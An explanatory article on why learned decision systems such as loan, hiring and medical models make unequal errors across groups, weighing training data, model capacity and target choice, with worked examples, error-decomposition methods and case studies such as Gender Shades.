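# Unjust outcomes from learned decision systems: the roles of model capacity and training data

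## How a consistent rule can produce unjust decisions

A learned decision system is a computer system that makes decisions using a rule fitted to past examples rather than written by hand. Lenders use such systems to screen loan applications, employers use them to filter job candidates, and some courts consult them on bail and parole. Part of their appeal is consistency, since a fitted rule always gives the same answer to the same application, while two loan officers may disagree. But a rule can have the lowest average error of all the rules its developers could have chosen and still reject, year after year, people from one group who would have repaid their loans. This can happen even though nobody intended it and the code contains no bug.

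The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) calls the practice behind these systems a leap of faith. Institutions find patterns that fit a population and then decide "as if all individuals were going to follow the rule of the aggregate". Any rule applied this way is wrong about some people, but we still need to explain why it is wrong so much more often in some groups than in others.

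### How a computer learns a rule

Developers start with a table of past cases, called the training data. Each row describes one person. Most columns hold features, such as income or the number of earlier loans, and one column holds the label, which records the outcome the developers want to predict. That outcome is called the target, and it may differ from what the decision is really about. *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation* (Morgenstern and Roth, 2021) gives the example of parole. The authorities want to know whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime after release, but nobody can observe that directly, so the label often records whether the police arrested the person for such a crime. A label that stands in for something else is called a proxy label.

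The learning method, or learner, then searches for a rule that predicts the label from the features. The simplest score for comparing rules is average error, the share of cases a rule gets wrong, but developers can also weight some kinds of mistake more heavily than others. *Classification*, a chapter of the same textbook, explains that if all mistakes count equally, the ideal rule predicts repayment whenever people with those features repay more than half the time. If lending to someone who won't repay costs more than refusing someone who would, the cut-off rises above half. In practice the learner can only approximate the ideal rule, because when there are many features, most combinations of them never appear in a finite table of data.

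The method also searches only within a model class, the set of rules it can express, which the developers choose before fitting starts. One class might hold only rules that add up points for each feature and compare the total with a cut-off. Such a rule must treat a long credit history the same way for every applicant, whereas a large decision tree or a neural network can count it in favour of some applicants and ignore it for others. Model capacity, which some authors call expressiveness, is the complexity of the patterns that a class can express.

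A rigid formula can make systematic errors for one group even when it is applied to everyone in the same way. The body mass index is an example, although it is not a learned model. It divides weight by the square of height, and doctors might flag everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes. According to *Classification*, the formula tends to overstate the risk for taller people.

A model underfits, meaning it misses a real pattern, when its capacity is too low or developers restrict that capacity during training. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, an underfitting model cannot reach a low error even on its own training examples. An overfitting model has a much higher error on new cases than on its training examples. Overfitting happens easily. Schmidt-Thieme points out in *Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides, that for any N points, no two of them at the same position,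 some polynomial of degree N − 1 passes through every one. The curve then fits the random variation in the sample as well.

To prevent this, developers use regularisation, which limits capacity on purpose, for instance by shrinking the model or by adding a penalty for complicated rules. On the whole this helps with new cases. But a pattern that holds only in a small part of the data does little to lower the average error, so it may not be worth the penalty, and the fitted rule then leaves it out. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the name "learning bias" for design choices, regularisation among them, that suit some subgroups less well than others. (Statisticians divide error more finely, into statistical bias, variance and noise, which correspond roughly to a model that is too rigid, a sample that is too small and features that leave something out.)

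### Counting the errors

Average error combines all mistakes into one figure, so it does not show who bears them. To find out, an auditor has to count mistakes separately for each group (people who share an attribute such as sex or ethnicity) and each kind of mistake. If "positive" means the applicant would repay, the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves, and the false negative rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender refuses. Many lenders treat default as the positive outcome, which swaps the two names and regularly causes confusion. The error gap is the difference between two groups on whichever measure the auditor chooses.

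A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs, here the share who would repay. Calibration applies to systems that give a score instead of a yes or no. A score is calibrated if 80% of people who receive a score of 0.8 repay, and likewise for every other score.

A calibrated score matches the overall repayment rate of the applicants who receive it, but it may misstate an individual applicant's chance of repaying. Suppose 100 applicants have a score of 0.8, 90 from one group and 10 from another. If 76 of the 90 and 4 of the 10 repay, the total is 80 and the score is calibrated, even though the repayment rate in the smaller group is only 40%. Developers can also check calibration within each group, but when base rates differ, an imperfect rule generally cannot be calibrated within each group and also have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups.

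### What internal consistency means

Here, a learned decision system is internally consistent when it applies one rule to everyone and that rule has the best average score the learner could find. Both conditions have some value. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, borrows a distinction from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman between two kinds of arbitrary decision. A decision can be arbitrary because the decision maker follows no fixed rule, or because there is no good reason for the rule, even if it is applied faithfully. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers is arbitrary only in the second sense.

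A learned rule is easier to justify than the coach's decisions, because it is fixed and weights each feature by how much it helps to predict the target. But this justification rests on the rule's average accuracy. A lender can tell its shareholders that the rule makes few mistakes overall, but that is a poor justification to give a refused applicant from a group for which it makes many.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) contains a short proof that seems to strengthen the case for the best-average rule. It shows that if a developer replaces that rule with any other available rule whose error rates for the groups differ from the original's, at least one group ends up worse off. If some group did better and none did worse, the new rule would have a lower average error, so the original would not have been the best on average.

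The same proof works for the rule that does best when every group counts equally, or under any other set of positive weights, so it cannot show that weighting groups by their size is the just way to choose a rule. The proof also covers only rules inside the model class, which the developers chose.

### A lender with two rules

Suppose a lender has records of 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Its model class contains two rules worth considering. Rule 1 uses the applicant's credit card history, and rule 2 uses their rent payment record. Card history predicts repayment well in group A, where nearly everyone has a card, but many reliable people in group B have never had one.

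| Share of correct decisions | Group A (900) | Group B (100) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 (card history) | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Rule 2 (rent record) | 85% | 90% | 85.5% |
| A model that combines both | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Rule 1 is right for 870 people (810 in group A and 60 in group B), and rule 2 is right for 855 (765 in A and 90 in B). If the model class does not allow a combination of the two, the learner picks rule 1. The error rate is then 40% for group B and 10% for group A. Group B makes up a tenth of the applicants but accounts for 40 of the 130 mistakes.

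These totals do not separate wrongful approvals from wrongful refusals. Suppose that 60% of each group would repay, and that rule 1 wrongly approves a tenth of the would-be defaulters in each. The remaining mistakes are wrongful refusals, which affect 54 of the 540 good payers in A and 36 of the 60 in B. Rule 1 is still correct for 87% of applicants overall, and the groups have the same base rate and false positive rate, but the false negative rate is 10% in A and 60% in B. The lender approves 58% of A and 28% of B. Among the people it refuses, one in seven in A would have repaid, compared with half in B.

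One remedy is to change the allocation, the share of the training data that comes from each group. If the lender trains on equal numbers from each group, rule 1 is right for 75% of the sample and rule 2 for 87.5%, so the learner picks rule 2. If b is B's share, rule 1 is right for 0.90 − 0.30b of the sample and rule 2 for 0.85 + 0.05b, so rule 2 is more accurate when b is above one seventh, or about 14%. Adding data without changing the allocation has no effect, since 9,000 applicants from A and 1,000 from B would still lead the learner to rule 1. Among the lender's actual applicants, rule 2 makes 30 fewer mistakes than rule 1 in group B but 45 more in group A.

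The other remedy is to change the model. A class with more capacity might include a rule that uses card history where there is one and the rent record where there is not. In the example, this rule is right for 90% of each group, so it improves accuracy for B without reducing it for A. This does not contradict the proof above, because the combined rule lies outside the class from which the learner first chose. The lender can keep its lopsided data if 100 cases from B are enough to fit the extra branch, but they may not be. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, warns that developers who make a model more complex to serve a minority run into overfitting.

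The lender made these 40 mistakes both because it had too few examples from B and because its model was too simple. Either more examples from B or a more complex model would have prevented most of them.

Morgenstern and Roth describe a college that tries to identify talented students from school records. At well-funded schools, talented students take Advanced Placement science courses, so taking none is a bad sign. At poorly funded schools that don't offer these courses, taking none is not evidence about talent. Talent may be equally common and equally easy to predict at both kinds of school, but each needs a different rule. If the college uses a single rule, it will get the one that fits the larger population, here the students at well-funded schools, and will mark down other students for not taking courses that were unavailable to them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* uses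 the term "aggregation bias" for applying one model to everyone when some subgroups need a different one.

The two remedies are not always interchangeable. In a toy example, Morgenstern and Roth take a single yes-or-no feature that always matches the label for a two-thirds majority and is always its opposite for the minority. Without access to group membership, the best rule is to follow the feature, which is always right for the majority and always wrong for the minority, an overall error of one third. Rebalancing the data achieves very little here, because with equal numbers from each group, every possible rule (follow the feature, reverse it, always say yes, always say no) is wrong half the time. A rule that also uses group membership makes no errors. But Morgenstern and Roth note that the law often forbids using group membership in lending and insurance, so a developer may not be free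 to use such a rule. This kind of reversal is plausible in practice. The *Introduction* chapter gives the example of filters for fake user names, where an unusual name may be suspicious in a culture in which most people share a small stock of names, while a common name should raise doubts in a culture in which names are mostly unique.

The lender also knows who belongs to group B, an advantage many organisations lack. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined models that detect an enlarged heart, using a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded information, such as patient demographics, and from 0.61 to 0.90 across groups that an algorithm found by searching for similar images. Such a search can be expected to find wider gaps than a fixed list of categories, but the groups it found were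 often recognisable, and the usual check by recorded categories had missed them.

A performance gap between groups does not prove an injustice either. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a model that is the best possible for every group will usually perform better on some groups than on others, because the groups differ in their features and in the outcomes being predicted. If the data do not represent the population, the comparison between groups may also be invalid. The lender's 40% is strong evidence of injustice mainly because the lender could have used a better rule.

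There are three main views of what causes unjust outcomes. The first is that the training data is at fault, because it may contain too few examples of some people or labels that reflect past prejudice. The second is that the model is at fault. *Bias in the Machine?* (2026) summarises the computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument that repairing the data is not enough and that developers must also examine how they design models. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, likewise argues that a model class unable to express a group's pattern will fail that group however much good data it gets. The third is that the choice of target is at fault. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, observe that an employer who wants "good" employees must first turn "good" into something measurable, and that this choice can put a group at a disadvantage before anyone fits a model. The views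 differ on whether more data from the underserved group or a larger model would close the gap, and on whether a decision can be unjust even when the model makes no avoidable error.

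## How to tell which cause is at work

The lending example was easy to diagnose because it included both rules and their accuracy for each group. Developers usually have only one fitted model and an error gap between groups. The gap may arise because the sample contains too few members of one group, the model class cannot express that group's pattern, or the recorded features predict the outcome less well for that group. New examples, a different model and extra features all cost money, so it is worth finding out which would help.

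In 2000 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos showed how to split a model's expected error into noise, statistical bias and variance. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) does this for each group separately, then subtracts one group's figures from the other's.

### Splitting the gap

The definitions use a thought experiment in which the developers repeatedly draw a training sample from the same population and fit a new model each time. These models would produce a range of predictions for an applicant with given features. The typical prediction is the average if the predictions are numbers, or the majority vote if they are yes or no. The ideal prediction is the one with the lowest expected error given those features.

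Noise is the expected error of the ideal prediction. It remains because people with the same features can have different outcomes. Statistical bias is the error of the typical prediction, measured against the ideal one. Variance is the average error of the individual models' predictions, measured against the typical one. Theorem 1 in the paper averages these quantities over the members of group a and shows that they account for the group's whole expected error:

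Eₐ = Nₐ + Bₐ + Vₐ

error gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Here E is expected error, N noise, B statistical bias and V variance. The formula is simplest for squared error, the square of the difference between prediction and outcome. Suppose two groups have these figures:

| Squared error | Noise | Statistical bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
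| Group 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The noise is the same in both groups, so the features are equally informative about each. The model accounts for 0.05 of the 0.08 gap, and the sample accounts for the other 0.03. Unlimited data of the same kind would therefore reduce the gap only to 0.05. A more flexible model might cut the statistical bias to 0.01 in both groups, but flexible models tend to vary more from sample to sample. If the variance doubled, the totals would be 0.13 and 0.19. The gap would shrink only to 0.06, and group 0 would be slightly worse off than before.

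According to Chen and colleagues, a large difference in statistical bias means that the model class is not flexible enough to fit both groups well. A difference in variance doesn't always mean that one group has too few examples, because it can also come from features that vary more in one group, combined with a high-capacity model. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyses a linear predictor that two groups share. A small sample from either group makes the predictor less accurate, and the same inaccuracy can harm one group more than the other because their features are distributed differently. Extra examples from either group can then help both.

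A difference in noise is harder to remove. Proposition 1 states that if the groups differ in noise, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it uses additional information or has more statistical bias or variance than the ideal predictor. The ideal predictor has no statistical bias or variance, so its gap equals the difference in noise, and only a difference in statistical bias or variance can offset it. If the noise is 0.10 in one group and 0.15 in the other, a developer who wants equal errors without new features has to add 0.05 of avoidable error to the first group. Chen and colleagues argue that most methods for making models fairer do something like this, and that it is justified only when the model is already close to ideal and nobody can measure anything else that would help.

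The decomposition also assumes that the labels are correct. A model that reproduces faulty labels perfectly has no measured error to split, so the method cannot test whether the prediction target is at fault. Faulty labels can also do more harm in some cases than in others. In the medical images studied in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), missed diagnoses in one group's training labels significantly lowered accuracy only where the images made the groups easy to tell apart.

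### Yes-or-no decisions

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that the plain sum of noise, statistical bias and variance applies only to squared error. Most of the decisions at issue here are yes or no, and their error is usually measured with zero-one loss, which counts a wrong decision as 1 and a right one as 0. For zero-one loss, the theorem needs two correction factors because two deviations from the ideal prediction can cancel.

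Suppose that 80% of applicants with a certain set of features repay, and that 70% of the models predict repayment for them. The ideal prediction is "repay", and the noise is 0.20. The typical prediction matches the ideal one, so the statistical bias is 0 and the variance is 0.30. Noise, bias and variance add up to 0.50, but the real error rate is 0.38, because the 70% of models that predict repayment are wrong about a fifth of the applicants and the other 30% are wrong about four fifths (0.14 + 0.24). The sum is too high because the models that predict default happen to be right about the applicants who do default.

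The theorem corrects for this by multiplying the noise by 2p − 1, where p is the share of models that agree with the ideal prediction. Here p is 0.7, so the factor is 0.4 and the error is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.38. The variance is also multiplied by a factor, +1 where the typical prediction matches the ideal one and −1 where it does not.

Suppose instead that only 30% of the models predict repayment. The majority now refuses these applicants, so the statistical bias is 1. The variance is still 0.30 but now takes the minus sign, and the noise factor is −0.4. The error is −0.08 + 1 − 0.30 = 0.62, compared with 0.80 if every model refused them. Disagreement between models therefore raises the error where the typical prediction is right and lowers it where the typical prediction is wrong. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) credits this observation to Domingos.

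False positive and false negative rates split in the same way, with the averages taken only over people who had the outcome in question. The noise factor depends on p, which depends on the model, so in yes-or-no decisions a developer cannot treat the noise part of a gap as a fixed property of the data.

### Estimating each part

Developers have one sample and can't draw hundreds more from the population, so they estimate variance by simulating those draws with a method called the bootstrap. A computer picks rows at random from the training data, putting each one back before it picks the next, until it has a new sample of the original size. It fits a model to that sample and repeats the process many times. The developers can see how much the predictions for each person vary across the models.

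A learning curve shows how error changes as the training sample grows. Developers fit the model to increasingly large parts of the data and each time record every group's error on held-out test cases. Chen and colleagues assume that for large enough samples a group's error follows the curve αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training examples. Here α sets how much error a small sample adds, β sets how fast that extra error shrinks, and δ is the error that remains however large the sample becomes. Earlier studies had found this shape for neural networks, nearest-neighbour methods and others.

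If the sample in the table had 1,000 rows and variance falls in proportion to 1/n, the curves are 10/n + 0.11 for group 0 and 40/n + 0.16 for group 1. With 4,000 rows the gap falls from 0.08 to 0.0575, but it never goes below 0.05, however many rows are added. In other cases the curves cross, sometimes twice, so a gap that closes at one sample size can open again at a larger one.

δ contains both the noise and whatever statistical bias remains in large samples, so a learning curve cannot separate the two. It is also hard to estimate. At practical sample sizes the first term dominates the curve, and when Chen and colleagues tried the method on artificial data, where they knew the true noise, extrapolating from small samples proved unreliable.

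A learning curve shows only whether more data in the same proportions would help, so a flat curve does not rule out a remedy in the data. In the lending example, ten times as much data changed nothing, so group B's curve would be flat at 40%. The decomposition would attribute the 30 avoidable percentage points to statistical bias, which suggests a problem with the model. Yet the lender could also have removed these errors by raising B's share of the data. Later researchers have therefore fitted formulas with separate terms for the number of examples from the group and the total number of examples.

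Developers estimate noise by checking how often people with nearly identical features have different outcomes. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) describes 100 people with identical recorded features, 50 of whom have the outcome. Any single prediction for them is wrong half the time, and finding more people like them would only confirm this. If just three people share a set of features and none has the outcome, there is very little evidence either way. In Adult, a set of US census records that fairness researchers often use, 37% of non-white people belong to sets of 25 or fewer people with identical features, compared with 9% of white people. Noise is therefore harder to measure this way for non-white people.

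More generally, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no estimate of noise is sure to approach the true value as the data grows unless one makes assumptions about the population. They suggest comparing two models on the same data instead. For squared error, the noise is the same for both models, so any change in the gap must come from statistical bias or variance. But for yes-or-no decisions, the noise factor may differ between the models, which makes a change in the gap harder to attribute.

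The last step is to search for clusters, subsets of people among whom the gap between groups is unusually large. If the available features leave much of the variation within a cluster unexplained, that cluster is a good place to look for new features. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, the chest X-ray study mentioned above, describes an extreme case, a subgroup in which the model flagged nearly everyone, detecting 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly clearing under 2% of the healthy ones. Another way to find people whom a model serves badly is to compare its predictions with those of a compressed copy, one with some of its weights removed.

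### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. In the Adult data, which covers 32,561 people, they used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They did not give the model the person's sex. It missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. It also wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of the lower-earning men and 3.3% of the lower-earning women. The overall error rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for men (with a margin of 6.9), even though the model missed a larger share of high-earning women.

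The gap in false negative rates fell by 40% as the training sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Chen and colleagues estimated from the fitted curves that with unlimited data this gap would be about 4 points and the gap in false positive rates about 8. The false positive gap was already 7.8 points, so more data of the same kind would hardly change it. Some of the remaining gap may be due to noise. The nearest-neighbour method gave noise estimates of 0.10 to 0.19 for men and 0.04 to 0.07 for women, although another method gave overlapping ranges for the two groups.

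The search for clusters found a wide gap between women and men among executives and managers, who made up 12% of the sample. The false negative rate in these jobs was 0.412 for women and 0.157 for men, compared with 0.543 and 0.461 in all other occupations. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features may explain more of the variation in men's pay than in women's in these jobs, and that finer job categories could help, though they had no such categories to test. Base rates may also contribute. A lower base rate tends to raise the false negative rate even for an ideal predictor, and about 10% of the women in the data earned over $50,000, compared with 30% of the men.

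The second study used data from 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital from the words in the clinical notes of the first 48 hours. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, though they made up only 3% of the sample and White patients made up 71%, so a group's share of the data cannot explain the whole pattern. Some of it may reflect mortality, which was lowest among Hispanic patients (10.3%) and highest in the group recorded as "Other" (18.4%), which also had the highest error rate. Mortality isn't the whole explanation either, because Black patients died at nearly the same rate as Hispanic patients (10.9%) but had a very different error rate.

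The gaps were wider within some diagnoses. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across ethnic groups, and among cardiac patients from 0.05 to 0.20. The learning curve for cancer patients suggested that more notes would not reduce the errors, so Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the whole dataset had only 832 Hispanic patients, and far fewer with cancer. When the researchers looked at false positives and false negatives separately, the confidence intervals of most groups overlapped.

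The book review data fits the sampling explanation best. The task was to predict ratings from the text of 13,244 reviews of books by 100 popular authors. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. Adding reviews in the same proportions lowered both errors but left a gap. Chen and colleagues then fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to an equal number. With linear regression, this reversed the gap, and the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's.

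They also read the fitted curves as evidence that the two sets of reviews were equally noisy, since δ was 0.0013 for women's books and 0.0011 for men's. But an error so close to zero would mean that, given enough data, a model could predict almost every rating exactly from the text. That is hard to believe, so the extrapolation is probably unreliable here. The experiment with the changed mix is much better evidence.

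### Redrawing the sample

These case studies rely mainly on learning curves. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, object that research using the decomposition, including the work of Chen and colleagues, does not measure variance directly, and that experimenters often cannot estimate noise or statistical bias directly. They also consider the typical prediction a poor reference point. If the models split almost evenly, adding a few more can change the majority answer. When one kind of mistake is weighted more heavily than the other, the formal definition of the typical prediction can select the minority's answer. For example, if 60 models predict yes and 41 predict no, and a mistaken yes counts twice as much as a mistaken no, the typical prediction is no.

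Cooper and colleagues measure disagreement between models instead. The self-consistency of a decision is the probability that two models, fitted to different training samples by the same process, agree about a given person. With B bootstrap models, of which B₀ say no and B₁ say yes, the estimate is

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The score is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With 101 models, scoring at least 0.75 requires 87 of them to agree.

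In COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half of the people in the test set, which means that at least 19 of 101 random forests disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so whether the system labelled them likely to reoffend depended almost entirely on which records were in the training sample. The pattern was nearly the same across racial groups, so a comparison of groups would have missed it. In the Adult data, self-consistency was above 0.9 for most decisions, but it was lower for men than for women.

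*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports similar instability in medical AI, where small changes in training altered individual patients' predictions even when the models' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable. However, the problem may be milder than a worst-case calculation suggests. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that the number of equally good models matters less than how much their predictions overlap, and the overlap may be large.

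Cooper and colleagues also found that individual models often had very different error rates for different groups. When they averaged over many models, most of these gaps nearly disappeared, without any method designed to make the models fairer. In one COMPAS experiment, the average gap in false positive rates was 2.1 percentage points, much smaller than earlier studies had reported. They found nearly equal error rates across groups in almost all their tests, including those on mortgage datasets with 244,107 and 576,978 records. The Adult data was one of two exceptions.

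If this is right, many published examples of unfair models owe more to an unlucky sample than to anything lasting in the data or the model class. But a small average gap doesn't make the model in use fair. Suppose half of the possible models have a false positive rate 10 points higher for group A, and the other half have one 10 points higher for group B. The average gap is zero, yet every model a court could adopt has a gap of 10 points. The decomposition also misses these gaps, because it averages over training samples before it compares the groups.

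An institution can get closer to the average by taking a majority vote of many models. Cooper and colleagues added a rule that the system makes no decision when self-consistency is below a threshold of 0.75. In the Adult data, this reduced the gap in false negative rates from 6.3 points to 4.1. The error rate was about 8% for the cases the system decided, compared with 17% for single models, and would have been close to 40% for the cases it left open. For COMPAS, though, the threshold would exclude almost half the people. Somebody still has to decide their cases, and the improved figures do not include those decisions. A second version, which averages once before applying the threshold, leaves fewer cases open but makes more errors. In the Adult data, it reduced the gap only to 5.8 points.

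A decision can be highly self-consistent and still be wrong. In the repayment example above, 70% of the models agreed with the ideal prediction in one case and 30% in the other. Self-consistency is 0.58 in both cases, but the error rates are 0.38 and 0.62. A majority vote lowers the error to 0.20 in the first case but raises it to 0.80 in the second. Redrawing the sample can reveal variance, but if the model class cannot express a group's pattern, that group may receive the same wrong decision every time. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) adds that existing consistency measures can miss some unstable decisions.

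### Newer diagnostic methods

Some recent methods are meant to estimate the gap that would remain in a perfect model, one without statistical bias or variance. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, estimate each person's true chance of the outcome given the features, then correct the group averages using outcomes that the model did not see in training. An ordinary audit measures the gap in a fitted model instead, and more test data can make it more misleading about the gap in the population. In their simulations, a model fitted to a small sample sometimes picked up a disparity that did not exist in the population, and a larger test set then gave a narrower confidence interval around the wrong value.

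Rudoler and colleagues compared the average predicted chance of a high income for men and women in the Adult data who did have one. In the fitted model, the average was 0.101 higher for men than for women, and the estimated gap in the population was 0.072. Most of the disparity therefore seems to come from how the recorded features relate to income, and a larger sample would not remove it. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between the two figures may be due to chance. The method also loses its advantage once a cut-off turns the scores into yes-or-no decisions, because it then gives the same estimates as an ordinary audit.

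Auditors can also compare two groups after giving them the same distribution of some third variable. Pfohl and colleagues show that this sometimes makes a gap disappear. For example, if a model for predicting death did worse in one ethnic group only because that group had more severely ill patients, it would do equally well in both groups once severity was held constant. The auditors would then know to look at how the model handles severe illness.

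*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) looks for the affected subgroups automatically. The method sorts the test cases by an attribute such as age, subtracts the average error from each of the model's errors, and keeps a running total of the results. The total stays near zero if the errors are unrelated to age, but if the model underestimates the income of everyone under 25, the total moves away from zero until the cases reach that age. A similar test on the squared errors shows where the errors are more spread out. The method then divides the cases at the point where the errors change and repeats the search in each part.

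In simulations with 500 cases, the better of two versions of the method Debelak tested correctly identified 89% of the differences in average error and 83% of the differences in spread. When the simulated minority had a higher error, the method detected this 91% of the time if the minority had 100 members but only 32% of the time if it had 50. Debelak uses "variance" for the spread of errors within one fitted model, whereas in the decomposition it means how much the model's predictions change from one training sample to the next. A wide spread of errors could equally come from noise, in which case a developer would waste money by collecting more examples.

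Causes also occur together, and a method that identifies a single cause cannot represent this. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, built artificial medical data in which they controlled the source of each disparity. Their diagnostic test was meant to distinguish between a model that relied on features that stood in for group membership, labels that contained more mistakes for one group, and no disparity. It was right in all 144 cases with at most one cause. In 48 runs with both causes present, it attributed the disparity to the model in 21 and to the labels in 27. In another 48 runs, the model was always the cause, but Roy and colleagues applied the test to the wrong features. The test reported no disparity in 36 of these runs and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12, and nothing in its output showed that it had failed.

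## The view that the training data is the cause

The best-known statement of the first view came in June 2020, during an argument on Twitter about PULSE, a Duke University program that turned low-resolution pictures of faces into sharp ones. Someone gave it a pixelated photo of Barack Obama, and it returned the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He wrote that most of the training photos showed white people, and that if the developers trained exactly the same system on photos from Senegal, "everyone will look African".

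### LeCun's argument and Gebru's objection

The Senegal example is a thought experiment that keeps the code fixed and changes only the data. If the faces change too, the code alone cannot have made them white. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, recorded the exchange, in which LeCun also made a historical argument. He said that seven years earlier, developers still designed most features by hand, and their choices were a primary cause of bias. Deep learning systems learn their own features from raw inputs such as pixels, which "leaves us with data as the primary source of bias".

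PULSE fits this account fairly well. Many different faces look the same when pixelated, so the program had to choose among the faces its image generator, StyleGAN, could produce. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020), the Duke researchers added a note to their paper saying that StyleGAN produced white faces much more often than others. They cited a study of generated faces in which 72.6% were white and 10.1% Black. The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room* adds that when the researchers trained the system on more diverse photos, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%.

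Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied to LeCun: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She had made the same point in a tutorial quoted by VentureBeat: "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math". She said that many people understood that datasets should be more diverse but ignored social and structural problems. Better data would not solve all of these problems. For example, a police force could use a face recognition system that is equally accurate for everyone and still search mostly for members of one group.

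LeCun answered that he had never meant data was the only cause. He listed five causes: the data, the features, the model's architecture, its training objective, and how people use it. So the two disagreed more about whether data should come first than about which causes exist. LeCun preferred to fix the problem by making each category equally frequent during training. Another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, objected that this was also an algorithmic choice.

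LeCun's explanation of PULSE is also incomplete. He wrote that the system made everyone look white because its training photos were mainly of white people. But a system that reproduced the proportions in its data would sometimes return faces that weren't white. To make nearly everyone look white, it also needs a method that favours the most common answer. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, made the related point in the same discussion that systems can amplify a small bias in their data.

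### Missing and rare groups

The simplest fault in a dataset is that it contains few or no members of a group. A model trained on no members of the group applies to them what it learned about other people. When there are only a few, the data provide little evidence of the group's pattern and, as in the lending example, mistakes about its members hardly affect the average error.

The most famous evidence for this problem is *Gender Shades*, an audit of products that classified faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the versions that Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a company based in China, offered in April and May 2017. Because 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in two existing test sets had lighter skin, they built a new test set from official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with a high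 share of women, in countries where most people have either dark or light skin. A dermatologist assigned each person to one of six skin types, and the researchers counted the first three as lighter and the last three as darker.

| Error rate | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
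| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the test set but accounted for well over half of each product's errors. The older test sets would have hidden most of this disparity. In one, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so an error rate of 34.7% among them would have added 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

The European photos tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison using just the 437 South African members, whose photos were more consistent. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Only 91 of the South Africans had lighter skin, so the error rate of zero for them is a rough estimate, but the other two products also did worst on darker-skinned women.

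The audit shows that the products failed some people far more often than others. The companies did not say what training data they had used, so the audit does not show that the data was the reason. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data.

A shortage of dark-skinned faces cannot easily explain the Face++ results on its own, since the product made fewer mistakes about darker-skinned men than about lighter-skinned women. It misclassified 21.3% of all women and 0.7% of all men, so part of the problem may have been where the company set the cut-off between "male" and "female". A stronger argument for the data view is that companies responded to the audit by collecting more data on the groups concerned, which often raised overall accuracy too, according to *Representation Matters* (Rolf,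 Worledge and colleagues, 2021).

### How error falls as examples are added

The formula for learning curves in the previous section had one term for the size of the sample. Rolf and colleagues use two, so that a group's own examples can count differently from everyone else's:

error of group g ≈ σ²n_g^(−p) + τ²n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the total number. The first term is error that only examples from the group can reduce, and the second is error that examples from any group can reduce. The exponents p and q set how fast the two terms shrink, and δ is again the error that remains.

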